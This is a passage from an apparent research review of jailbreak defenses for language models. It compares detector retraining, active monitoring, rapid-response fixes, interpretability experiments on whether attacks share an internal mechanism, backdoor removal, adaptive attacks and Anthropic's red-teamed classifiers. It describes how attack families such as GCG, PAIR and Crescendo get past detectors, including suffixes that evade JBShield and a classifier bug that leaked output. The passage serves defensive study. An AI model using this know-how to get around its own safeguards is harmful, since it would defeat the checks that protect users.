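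Weekly retraining cut the overall share of jailbreaks the detector missed from 4.2% to 0.3%. The result was the same whether people labeled the new prompts or the detector labeled them itself.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Self-training means retraining a detector on labels it assigned itself. People label only the initial data. Each week after that, the current detector labels all the new prompts as malicious or harmless. The developer adds them to the training data as if the labels were correct and trains a new version for the following week.

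Retraining a detector on its own labels works if attacks change slowly. The detector still correctly labels an exploit that differs a little from last week's, and training on that label lets the next version recognize exploits that differ slightly more. But if the detector labels a new exploit as harmless, the next version is trained to label similar prompts as harmless too.

Piet and colleagues tested self-training under less favorable conditions. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

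| Detector and training | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one month of initial data, retrained weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Same, one week of initial data | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Same, one week of initial data, retrained monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month, retrained weekly | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama with only its final classifying layer trained, one month, retrained weekly | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

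Except in the first row, self-training did about as well as not retraining, while retraining on human labels worked in every case. These were mostly single runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Still, self-training seems to depend on the detector already being very accurate when it starts labeling.

Retraining on only part of the new data to save computing power also did not help. When the researchers kept only the half of the prompts that the detector was least certain about, it caught 97.8%, slightly less than the detector that was never retrained. The detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, and without the easy ones there are fewer correct labels to outweigh the mistakes.

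### Two attack families missing from the data

The same study also tested the self-trained detector on two attack families missing from the collection, GCG and AutoDAN. The team generated 24 reusable GCG attacks and 32 AutoDAN attacks and combined each with 50 harmful requests. About three-quarters of the resulting prompts got a harmful answer from the model. The detector caught 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

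A detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over most of a year but missed at least 86% of successful attacks from families it had never seen. Self-training alone could not have fixed this, because the detector would have labeled most of these attacks harmless.

The difference is less surprising given how the collection was made. The 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts come from only 76 exploits, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average. An exploit that was popular in March could turn up again in December with a different harmful request. Many of the later prompts are therefore new requests in known templates, which is the weakest kind of novelty. The published scores don't separate exploits that first appeared after training from earlier ones that recurred.

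The later attacks in a time split can therefore be much like the earlier ones. The small loss of accuracy in this test is evidence that popular, reusable jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, but much weaker evidence of how a detector would handle a new technique.

The collection is also limited to jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, that fit into a single message and that work with many different requests. Its attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it. Votes on a website are an indirect measure of which jailbreaks people used, and the data ends in 2023, when models and attacks were much simpler than they are now.

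### Detecting attacks by what they do

The same two families were a test for a second method, which Piet and colleagues call active monitoring. Instead of comparing a prompt with known attacks, it checks whether the prompt can get a model to answer harmful requests. It needs no training on jailbreaks and has three steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
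2. Another language model separates the prompt into the exploit and the harmful request, which it did correctly in 95% of a test set.
3. The monitor combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and gives them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm helps separate reusable jailbreaks from other prompts that produce harmful answers. A long story written to get one particular answer may lead the model to ignore each substituted request and give that answer all ten times, which counts as only one kind. If the prompt contains no jailbreak, the model should refuse most of the ten requests.

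The monitor caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. Most of those it missed contained nonsensical text, which made the exploit hard to separate from the request. On the main collection, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. It therefore did worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks but much better on the two new families. Some of its false alarms came from the moderation tool, which sometimes reacted to words such as "wound" in harmless text.

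The monitor caught about three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector had missed. It needs the model's answer, so it can't stop an attack at the input as a classifier does. It also looks only for reusable jailbreaks, so an attack written for a single request can get past it. Its main use would be to find new attacks that people can label and add to a classifier's training data.

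### Repairing a detector after one example

After developers find a new attack, they can try to block others like it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with very few examples. The study used six kinds of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by an input classifier.

For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers took one successful example and had a language model make 1,000 attempts to adapt it to other harmful requests. They fine-tuned the classifier on these variants and harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before. The average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new examples of the same attacks.

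The attack success rate fell by 93.6% on altered versions of known attacks, which Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution". An altered version might disguise the text with a different code or add another instruction to the same basic technique, so these tests measure protection against modified attacks, not against new families. The result is still useful because an attacker whose method has just stopped working may well try modifying it first.

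Fine-tuning on the full set of generated variants lowered the attack success rate to about 1.3% across both sets of attacks, compared with 12% when the training data only repeated the original examples. Lists of text patterns written by a language model also blocked the original attacks well, but they were much less effective against altered versions.

The experiment assumes that the developer can recognize a successful attack afterward. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach suits cases where a single failure does little harm, because even a quick repair comes after the first attacks have succeeded.

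### New threats to a working guardrail in 2026

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a guardrail (a detector that screens a model's inputs and outputs) from April to June 2026. The guardrail, a fine-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters, belongs to the Chinese security company Sangfor. The paper describes six threats that got past it, three of them jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects that its training had not covered.

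After each threat, a largely automated system generated about 4,000 examples, selected some of them, and trained a new version of the detector on all the data collected so far. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect. The tests used mostly real customer traffic.

| New threat, in order | Original guardrail | Version just before this threat's training | Version just after |
|---|---|---|---|
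| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The first two columns of scores show that training on earlier threats raised the guardrail's score on the next one by only 3 to 11 points. The gain was this small even for the last threat, which came after five rounds of retraining. Training on the threat itself added 11 to 74 points. The guardrail's scores on threats it had already been trained on stayed above 95.

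The scores before retraining probably understate how well the guardrail would do on a typical new attack. Ming and colleagues studied these threats because they had got through, so the table leaves out new attacks that the guardrail already blocked. A threat can also be new to one detector but not to another. Qwen3Guard-8B, an open detector, scored 93.4 on the classical Chinese requests without any of this training, but only 21.2 on the misinformation about sovereignty.

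F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes. The original guardrail had a fairly good score of 84.1 on role-play even though it flagged 66.9% of the harmless prompts. It caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, but it treated almost all role-play as an attack. On gambling, it made the opposite mistake and caught only 42.6% of the harmful prompts. Retraining brought the false alarm rate below 2% in both cases.

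The retrained guardrail also scored well, from 92.4 to 97.1, on academic attacks that used the same three jailbreak techniques but were not in its training data. It had apparently learned the techniques and not just the wording of Sangfor's examples. Here too, training only on difficult examples lowered F1, by eight or nine points in the two rounds where the researchers tried it.

The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Each of the six rounds took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. The system failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and people had to take over. It handles only single requests and single exchanges. Several members of the team work for Sangfor.

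### Noticing that an attack is new

Those 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before someone notices a threat. At Sangfor, staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. To find new subjects, the system also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that are unusually far from the training data, and staff decide whether those conversations are harmful.

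*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a more automatic approach, in which a guardrail detects unusual prompts and trains on them. In its own test, the guardrail adapted to ten attacks one after another and still recognized the earlier ones. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, it never marked either kind of misinformation as unusual, since both looked like ordinary text. Its F1 on sovereignty stayed at 18.8. It marked only 20% to 60% of the prompts from the other four threats as unusual.

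A series of prompts may provide better evidence than a single one. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether recent attack prompts could all come from one known attack method. For each known method, they measure how far a new prompt's internal representation in the target model is from that method's typical prompts, and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+m}{n+1}$$

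where $n$ is the number of stored prompts from that method and $m$ is the number of them that are at least as far away as the new one. If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, $p$ is 0.05, so the new prompt would be unusual for that method.

One of the two detectors, Persist-3, averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if no known method fits well for three steps in a row. It identified 45.8% of unseen attack sources. The other detector uses the whole history and identified 64.8%, but old prompts can influence it for longer. When added to an existing guardrail, the two detectors sent 7 to 10 percentage points more of the successful jailbreaks for stricter review.

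Both detectors still missed many new sources, even though the test conditions were easier than real use. The detectors received a series of attack prompts from one source at a time, whereas a real service receives attacks from many people mixed with harmless requests.

Developers of leading models also rely on quick repairs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, and that fixing a fundamental weakness can take weeks or months. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in October 2025 that responding quickly to prompt injections does not protect the first users hit by a new attack.

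OpenAI tries to shorten this period by finding attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that discovered a new class of injections, which OpenAI then used to retrain its browser agent. The company gave no success rates from before or after the retraining.

Frequent retraining also gives attackers a chance to tamper with the training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can corrupt the examples generated for a rapid repair, making the updated classifier block harmless prompts or miss jailbreaks. A developer who retrains every week therefore has to check the new training data as well as the new detector.

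## Experiments on whether attacks share an internal mechanism

Developers would like a defense that also stops future attacks, so that they don't have to repair it after each new one. This might be possible if role-play, optimized suffixes and other techniques all succeed by making the same change inside a model. A defense that blocked this change should then also stop new techniques that depend on it.

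The hypothesis is that known attacks cause the same change inside the model, and that future attacks will need to cause it too. Experiments have mostly tested the first part. Some found that different attacks produce similar activations, but the similarity could be a side effect of the attacks rather than the reason they work. A stronger test is to undo the change and see whether the attacks fail. Even if they do, a future attack might still succeed without the change, so undoing it isn't guaranteed to stop future attacks.

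### Using one attack's vector against another

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from steering vectors, directions in activation space that researchers add or subtract to change a model's behavior. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, started with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each of four open chat models, they selected 12 to 14 types that worked well and built a vector for each.

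To build a vector, they compared the model's activations on the same request with and without the jailbreak. The vector for jailbreak type $j$ is the average difference:

$$v_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(a_{\text{jail}}(x)-a_{\text{base}}(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of requests, and the two $a$ terms are the activations in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the jailbreak moved them from (1, 2) to (4, 2) on one request and from (0, 1) to (2, 3) on another. The differences are (3, 0) and (2, 2), and their average, (2.5, 1), is the vector. Each difference compares the same request with and without the jailbreak, so the request's subject largely cancels out and the vector mostly reflects what the jailbreak adds.

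The cosine similarity between the vectors for different jailbreak types was always positive and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the jailbreaks have something in common. But some of what they share may be unrelated to how they succeed. Most jailbreaks make a prompt longer and add instructions about how to answer, and these changes could affect every vector.

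Ball and colleagues therefore also tested how the vectors affect jailbreaks. For each type of jailbreak, they took 20 successful examples that they had not used to build that type's vector. They subtracted each vector from the model's activations at every token and counted how many jailbreaks of all types still worked. Without any subtraction, the success rate was 100%, because they had selected only jailbreaks that worked. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

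| Model | Vectors tested | Vectors that cut success below 5% | Success with the weakest vector | Success with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 12 | 13% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 11 | 14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 12 | 12 | 0.4% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 14 | 9 | 11% | 71% |

These averages include each vector's own jailbreak type, but that is only one of 12 to 14 types. Even if the weakest vector on Vicuna 13B had stopped every jailbreak of its own type, jailbreaks of the other types would have succeeded only about 14% of the time.

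The vector built from GCG suffixes, which are meaningless strings, stopped every jailbreak in the test on all three models where Ball and colleagues tried it. When they instead added the vectors while the models processed plain harmful requests, between 27% and 93% of the requests succeeded, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

### Undoing an attack or causing a refusal

Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the model's activations toward those of a plain harmful request, which the model usually refuses. Any vector built this way therefore likely includes whatever separates complying from refusing, and subtracting it might stop jailbreaks simply by making the model refuse almost anything. Steering can cause refusals even when there is no attack to undo. Ball and colleagues made a model refuse harmless questions by adding another vector, the difference between its activations on harmful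 and harmless questions.

A control on harmless prompts would help settle this. Researchers could give the model harmless requests, some plain and some in the jailbreak templates, and subtract the same vectors at the same strength. If the model still answered, subtracting the vectors would be undoing something specific to harmful requests. If it refused, subtracting them would mainly be triggering refusal, whatever the request. The main results of the 2024 study don't include this control.

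*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests a different intervention on harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks. The method skips layers whose activations resemble those of known jailbreaks. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, though the test counted garbled output as a successful defense. It left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied models that take both images and text. It estimated a jailbreak direction from one category of harm, such as violence or financial harm, and used it to defend against four others. The average attack success rates were within 1.8 percentage points of those for the study's standard direction. This is evidence that the direction does not depend on the subject of the request. But the direction came from comparing jailbroken requests with refused ones, so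 it too may control refusal in general.

Such a switch could still be useful if the developer applied it only to suspicious prompts. The protection would then depend on a detector to find those prompts, and detectors often miss new kinds of attack.

### Reduced harmfulness as the common change

One possible shared mechanism is that jailbreaks make the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested seven attack methods on five models. It trained probes to separate harmful from safe prompts and found that the jailbreaks moved the model's activations toward those of safe prompts. The attacks also strengthened components that favor agreement and weakened those that favor refusal.

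Ball and colleagues found a similar reduction in harmfulness for most jailbreaks, although it was much smaller on MPT 7B. The size of the reduction did not match how well a jailbreak worked. Hiding a request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest reductions but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. Giving the model an evil persona caused a smaller reduction on Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded 97% of the time.

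There is also direct evidence against this explanation. In a 2023 study led by Andy Zou, the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, according to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026). The study covered only two types of jailbreak, but it shows that an attack can succeed without preventing the model from recognizing the harm.

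### Predicting whether a new attack will succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for a shared mechanism in another way. They tested whether a probe that has learned to predict the success of some attacks can also predict the success of a new one. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for a total of 10,800 attempts. (Multiplying the two gives 10,500, so the total probably includes the 300 requests without an attack.)

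They ran the attempts on five small open models, and an automatic judge decided which had succeeded. They then trained the probes to predict the judge's verdict from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

When training and test data contained the same methods, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than chance. That can happen if a feature that accompanied success in the training attacks accompanies failure in the new one. Linear probes and two kinds of small neural network gave similar results.

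The exception was Ministral 8B, a model without explicit safety training, on which all the probes did consistently better. This may be partly because they had more successful attacks to learn from. The best attack method succeeded more than 90% of the time on Ministral 8B, but only 14% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B, or on about 42 of 300 requests.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. They acknowledge that a universal feature could still exist in a form their probes can't detect. A probe's accuracy on a new attack also depends on a threshold learned from other attacks, so the probe could rank the new prompts fairly well and still mislabel many of them.

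### Harmful answers that look benign inside the model

Different attacks might also share a mechanism in the model's answer rather than in the prompt. Circuit breakers are based on this idea and are meant to respond to the internal states behind harmful output, whatever attack produced it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether those states look the same after a long conversation.

They trained probes on answers to single requests, using the same harmful and benign text used to train the circuit breakers. The probes classified individual tokens with 99.7% accuracy on the original Llama-3-8B and 99.9% on the version with circuit breakers. The tokens were split at random into training and test data, so parts of the same answer could be in both.

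The researchers then applied the probes to the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations. They kept each answer the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model processed with it. As they added more of the conversation, the probe tended to classify a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful. With the whole conversation included, it classified most of the tokens as benign. When they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the share classified as harmful rose significantly.

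This may help explain why Crescendo often succeeded against circuit breakers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have reacted to something other than harmfulness, since they were trained only on single exchanges and a long conversation could change the activations for unrelated reasons. The division into turns doesn't explain the effect, because the results were almost the same when the entire conversation was put into a single user message. A further control would be to place a harmful answer after a long, unrelated and harmless conversation. If the probes classified that answer as benign too, the length of the context would be a likely cause.

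### JBShield and its successor

JBShield is a defense based on the idea that jailbreaks share internal signals. It looks for two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers reported that attacks adapted to JBShield had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B. However, the jailbreak signal was not universal. JBShield computes it separately for each attack family from about 30 examples, so it needs to know the family in advance.

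Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, retested JBShield on the same model with suffix attacks designed to get past it. The attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five setups, excluding requests for which the search produced no usable suffix. Counting all 500 requests, about 43% succeeded.

The jailbreak signal remained strong in all of these attacks, but the signal for harmful content was almost always too weak for JBShield to detect. JBShield raised an alarm only when it detected both, so it rarely raised one. The signal for harmful content had been reliable on earlier attacks, but an attack could succeed without it.

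The same study proposes a replacement called RTV, which doesn't depend on attacks all causing the same change. It measures how closely a model's activations match its refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It flags a prompt if these 15 numbers fit neither the usual pattern for harmless prompts nor the one for plainly harmful prompts. Like MTK, RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

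Derya and Sunar set RTV's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. The table compares RTV with JBShield on nine standard attack families.

| Attack family | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewriting by another language model) | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved prompts) | 97% | 72% |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 98% | 88% |
| Human-written jailbreaks (IJP) | 91% | 96% |
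| Five other families | 97% to 100% | 100% |

RTV did worse than JBShield on three attack families, but JBShield had examples of every family and RTV had none. When attackers knew exactly how RTV worked, their suffix attacks succeeded 7% of the time and needed about 13 times as many search steps as those against JBShield.

This result is promising, but it comes from one small model and from attackers who used only suffixes. RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts even though nobody had adapted them to evade it. An attacker who knew this would probably start with fluent rewriting instead of suffixes.

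### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because steering and prediction test different things. A strong push toward refusal could stop attacks that each got past refusal in a different way, so successful steering is little evidence that the attacks share a mechanism.

Kirch and colleagues found this difference within a single study. Their neural-network probes predicted poorly on attacks left out of training, but using such probes to change the model's activations did affect its behavior. Pushing the activations toward compliance nearly doubled the success rate of plain harmful requests, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

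The two main studies also differed in which prompts they compared. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. A feature shared by every jailbreak, successful or not, would appear in Ball's steering vectors but would not help Kirch's probes predict success.

The result also depends on where in the text researchers read the activations. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B represents harmfulness and refusal, both at the end of the prompt and during the answer, using successful attacks of three types.

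| Attack | Harmfulness after the prompt | Refusal after the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona jailbreak (DAN) | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| PAIR | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| CodeAttack (request disguised as code) | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The three attacks look quite different after the prompt, but during the answer the first two look like ordinary harmful requests. A study that examines only the prompt could therefore find separate mechanisms where a study of the answer finds a common one. Surprisingly, the model complied under PAIR even though its refusal signal was strong, so that signal alone evidently doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

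Chua and colleagues used these results to design a defense that trains the model to produce both signals together on harmful text, in the prompt and in the answer, so that an attack can't suppress just one. Averaged over four attacks, the defense reduced the success rate by a factor of 4.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. The training also includes ordinary examples of refusals, so the reduction doesn't prove that linking the signals was responsible. The defense also depends on signs of harm appearing in the answer, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found much weaker signs of harm after long conversations.

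Other researchers doubt that a single explanation covers all attacks. Kumar and Ahuja looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a model refuse a particular jailbreak. On a Llama model they needed six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. This shows that a few changes can be enough to stop a given jailbreak, but not how much those changes differ between attacks.

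*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared four measures of what attacks do inside a model. Only one was significantly related to an attack's success: how much the attack changed the paths by which information flows from input to output. The correlation was 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in success. The suppression of safety features was not significantly related to success.

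The models also differ. Ball and colleagues used chat models from 2023 and early 2024, some of which had little safety training. Attacks on such models may have to get past only one weak barrier, while attacks on better-trained models face several. The better predictions on Ministral 8B fit this idea, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Researchers also say an attack transfers when it was developed on one model and works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this with 20 open models and 10,329 attack prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. They generated ten answers to each prompt with each model.

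They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. They then divided the number of neighbor pairs found in both models by the number found in at least one. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbors of every prompt, each prompt would have 50 shared neighbors out of 150 different ones, a similarity of 0.33.

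The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate other models' harmless answers. This made the models more similar and the attacks more transferable, so similarity probably causes attacks to transfer better.

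When an attack transfers between similar models, that is good evidence that it exploits something they share. It doesn't show whether a defense against one attack will work against another. Two models could have the same ten weaknesses, so that every attack transfers between them, even if each weakness needs its own fix.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is more relevant to defenses, because its method chooses a defense for a new model based on what worked for the most similar known model. But this too is transfer between models, not between attacks.

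### Why future attacks may not share the mechanism

Even if researchers proved that nearly all known attacks cause the same internal change, blocking that change might not stop nearly all future attacks. Attackers keep only what works, so the attacks a defender meets later are not a random sample of all possible attacks.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Attackers try 1,000 new ideas, 950 of which cause the common change. A defense blocks 98% of those and 10% of the other 50, so 19 attacks that cause the change get through, along with 45 that don't. Attacks that don't cause the change make up 5% of the ideas tried but about 70% of the successful ones. If attackers share what worked and build on it, later ideas will increasingly be of this kind.

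Blocking the common change still helped in this example. Only 64 of 1,000 ideas succeeded, so an attacker would need longer to find a method that works. But many people can use a single reusable method, so whether any idea succeeds may matter more than how many fail.

The argument would not apply if no attack could succeed without the change. By definition, a successful attack has to make the model produce the harmful answer instead of refusing, but many different internal states might lead to that result. To show that one of these states is necessary, researchers would have to search hard for attacks that avoid it and fail to find any. A survey of existing attacks can't show this, because their inventors had no reason to avoid that state.

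In the JBShield results, a signal that was reliable on past attacks became unreliable once attackers had a reason to suppress it. RTV did better, possibly because the attackers' two goals conflict. They have to weaken refusal while keeping the activations close to those of a harmless prompt, and Derya and Sunar found that suffixes rarely achieved both. Such a conflict is better evidence that a defense will last than similarity among past attacks, but this evidence too covers only the kinds of attack the researchers tried.

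Researchers usually measure how similar attacks are on an undefended model, but defense training can change how a model represents harmful requests and refusals. Abbas and colleagues found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions. Two attacks that look similar inside the original model may therefore look different after such training.

### What a direct test would require

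A direct test would measure how similar attacks are before anyone trains the defense, and use this to predict how well the defense will work on attacks left out. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a model and at least ten attack families that succeed often on it.
2. Measure the internal similarity of every pair of families. Use harmless requests in the same templates to subtract the effects of length and format.
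3. Write down a prediction of how much training on each family will protect against each of the others.
4. Train a separate defense on each family and test it on all the others. Adjust the defenses so that they refuse equally many harmless prompts.
5. Compare the predictions with the results, and with simpler predictions based on how similar the attacks' wording is or how strong each attack is.
6. Repeat the test with attacks that appeared later and with attacks designed to avoid the shared change.

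Ten families would give 90 combinations of a training family and a different test family. If internal similarity predicted the results better than similarity in wording did, developers could use it to estimate how well a defense would protect against a new family. The last step is necessary because of the selection argument, since a prediction that works for attacks invented independently of the defense may fail for those invented in response to it.

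No test of this kind appears to have been published for jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues came fairly close, because they measured both how similar their vectors were and how each vector affected other attacks. The vector for a jailbreak that asks for a Wikipedia article was less similar to the others and was one of the weakest on both Vicuna models, as the hypothesis predicts. But it worked almost perfectly on Qwen1.5 14B. Most vectors worked so well that there was little variation for similarity to predict. Steering a model with a vector also differs from training a defense.

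The closest match is a study of backdoors, the hidden triggers also known as trojans. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) first measured how different triggers, all meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, change its activations. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a literary style.

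The researchers then planted their own backdoor in a model that already had an unknown one, and trained the model to refuse when their trigger appeared. This also disabled the unknown backdoor. Across three models and three types of trigger, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell from between 55% and 93% to at most 7%. Ordinary refusal training was much less effective, leaving success rates of 24% to 88% on Llama-3.1-8B, so teaching the model to refuse more does not fully explain the result.

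This experiment rightly measures similarity first and then tests protection against an unknown backdoor. But it does not show that more similarity brings more protection, because nearly all the backdoors almost disappeared, and the remaining differences amount to a few prompts out of 99. When the known backdoor had a different purpose, adding an insult to the answer, removing it did not reliably disable the backdoor for harmful requests.

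Backdoors are also an easier case than jailbreaks. Training installs each backdoor using examples of the same behavior, which may make the internal changes alike, whereas a jailbreak has to exploit weaknesses the model already has. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defense against attackers who knew about it, and note that such attackers might build a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of the defender's own backdoors.

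## Tests by attackers who adapt, and evidence from deployed systems

A real attacker can see which attempts fail and change them. Held-out attacks stay fixed, so testing a defense against them can give very different results from testing it against an attacker who adapts.

### An average and a search

A fixed test reports an average. If $s(a,D)$ is the probability that attack $a$ gets past defense $D$, the attack success rate on $n$ held-out attacks is

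$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i,D)$$

An attacker who adapts needs only the best attack available:

$$\max_{a\in R_B(D)} s(a,D)$$

Here $R_B(D)$ is the set of attacks that the attacker can find against the defense $D$ with a budget $B$ of time, money and queries. Unlike the held-out attacks, this set depends on the defense, because the attacker learns from each failure.

Ranking defenses by how many held-out attacks they stop can give the opposite order from ranking them by how long an attacker needs to get past them. Suppose defense X stops 99 of 100 held-out attacks, but anyone can adapt the remaining one to a new request within an hour. Defense Y stops only 95, but adapting any of the other five takes a month. Y gives more protection against a persistent attacker, despite its lower score on the fixed test.

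Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past most of twelve published defenses, showing that static tests can greatly overstate robustness. Against two defenses that rely on giving the model extra instructions, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much work that took. A company that runs a defended model also cares how much work an attack takes, and developers have tried to measure it.

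### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes its two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

The training data starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on each subject. Developers can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating examples, without waiting for attackers to supply them.

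Besides using the rules, the team altered the examples with translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques, and had a model generate more attacks from descriptions of such techniques. The classifiers had therefore trained on versions of known attack families, even though the examples were synthetic.

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Their goal was a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a field. To test for this, the team gave them ten questions to get answered and paid up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

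The testers knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports covered all ten questions. Nine covered more than six, but none covered more than five when answers had to match the unprotected model's level of detail.

One report that at first seemed completely successful depended on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues reasonably treat this as a flaw in the deployment rather than the classifier, but a real attacker could still have exploited it.

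They focus on universal jailbreaks because a complicated process has many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with most of them. In a simplified model based on their most successful tester, an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. With ten independent steps, the chance of ten detailed answers would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since a technique that works on one question may well work on the next. Some attackers will also know part of the process already.

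The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to use. An improved version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. These 5,681 attempts used techniques and text changes that were absent from the generated training data, and some were entirely new. However, the team seems to have set the classifiers' thresholds on a larger collection that included these attempts, so the attempts were not strictly held out.

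A bigger limitation is that the human testers attacked only the prototype, which withstood them but refused almost half its traffic. The usable system withstood automated attacks, but the study doesn't show whether it would also withstand human testers.

The study also provides some evidence on model size, which the adversarial training experiments mostly lacked. Among classifiers of five sizes from one model series, the larger input classifiers had smaller generalization gaps.

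### The second version

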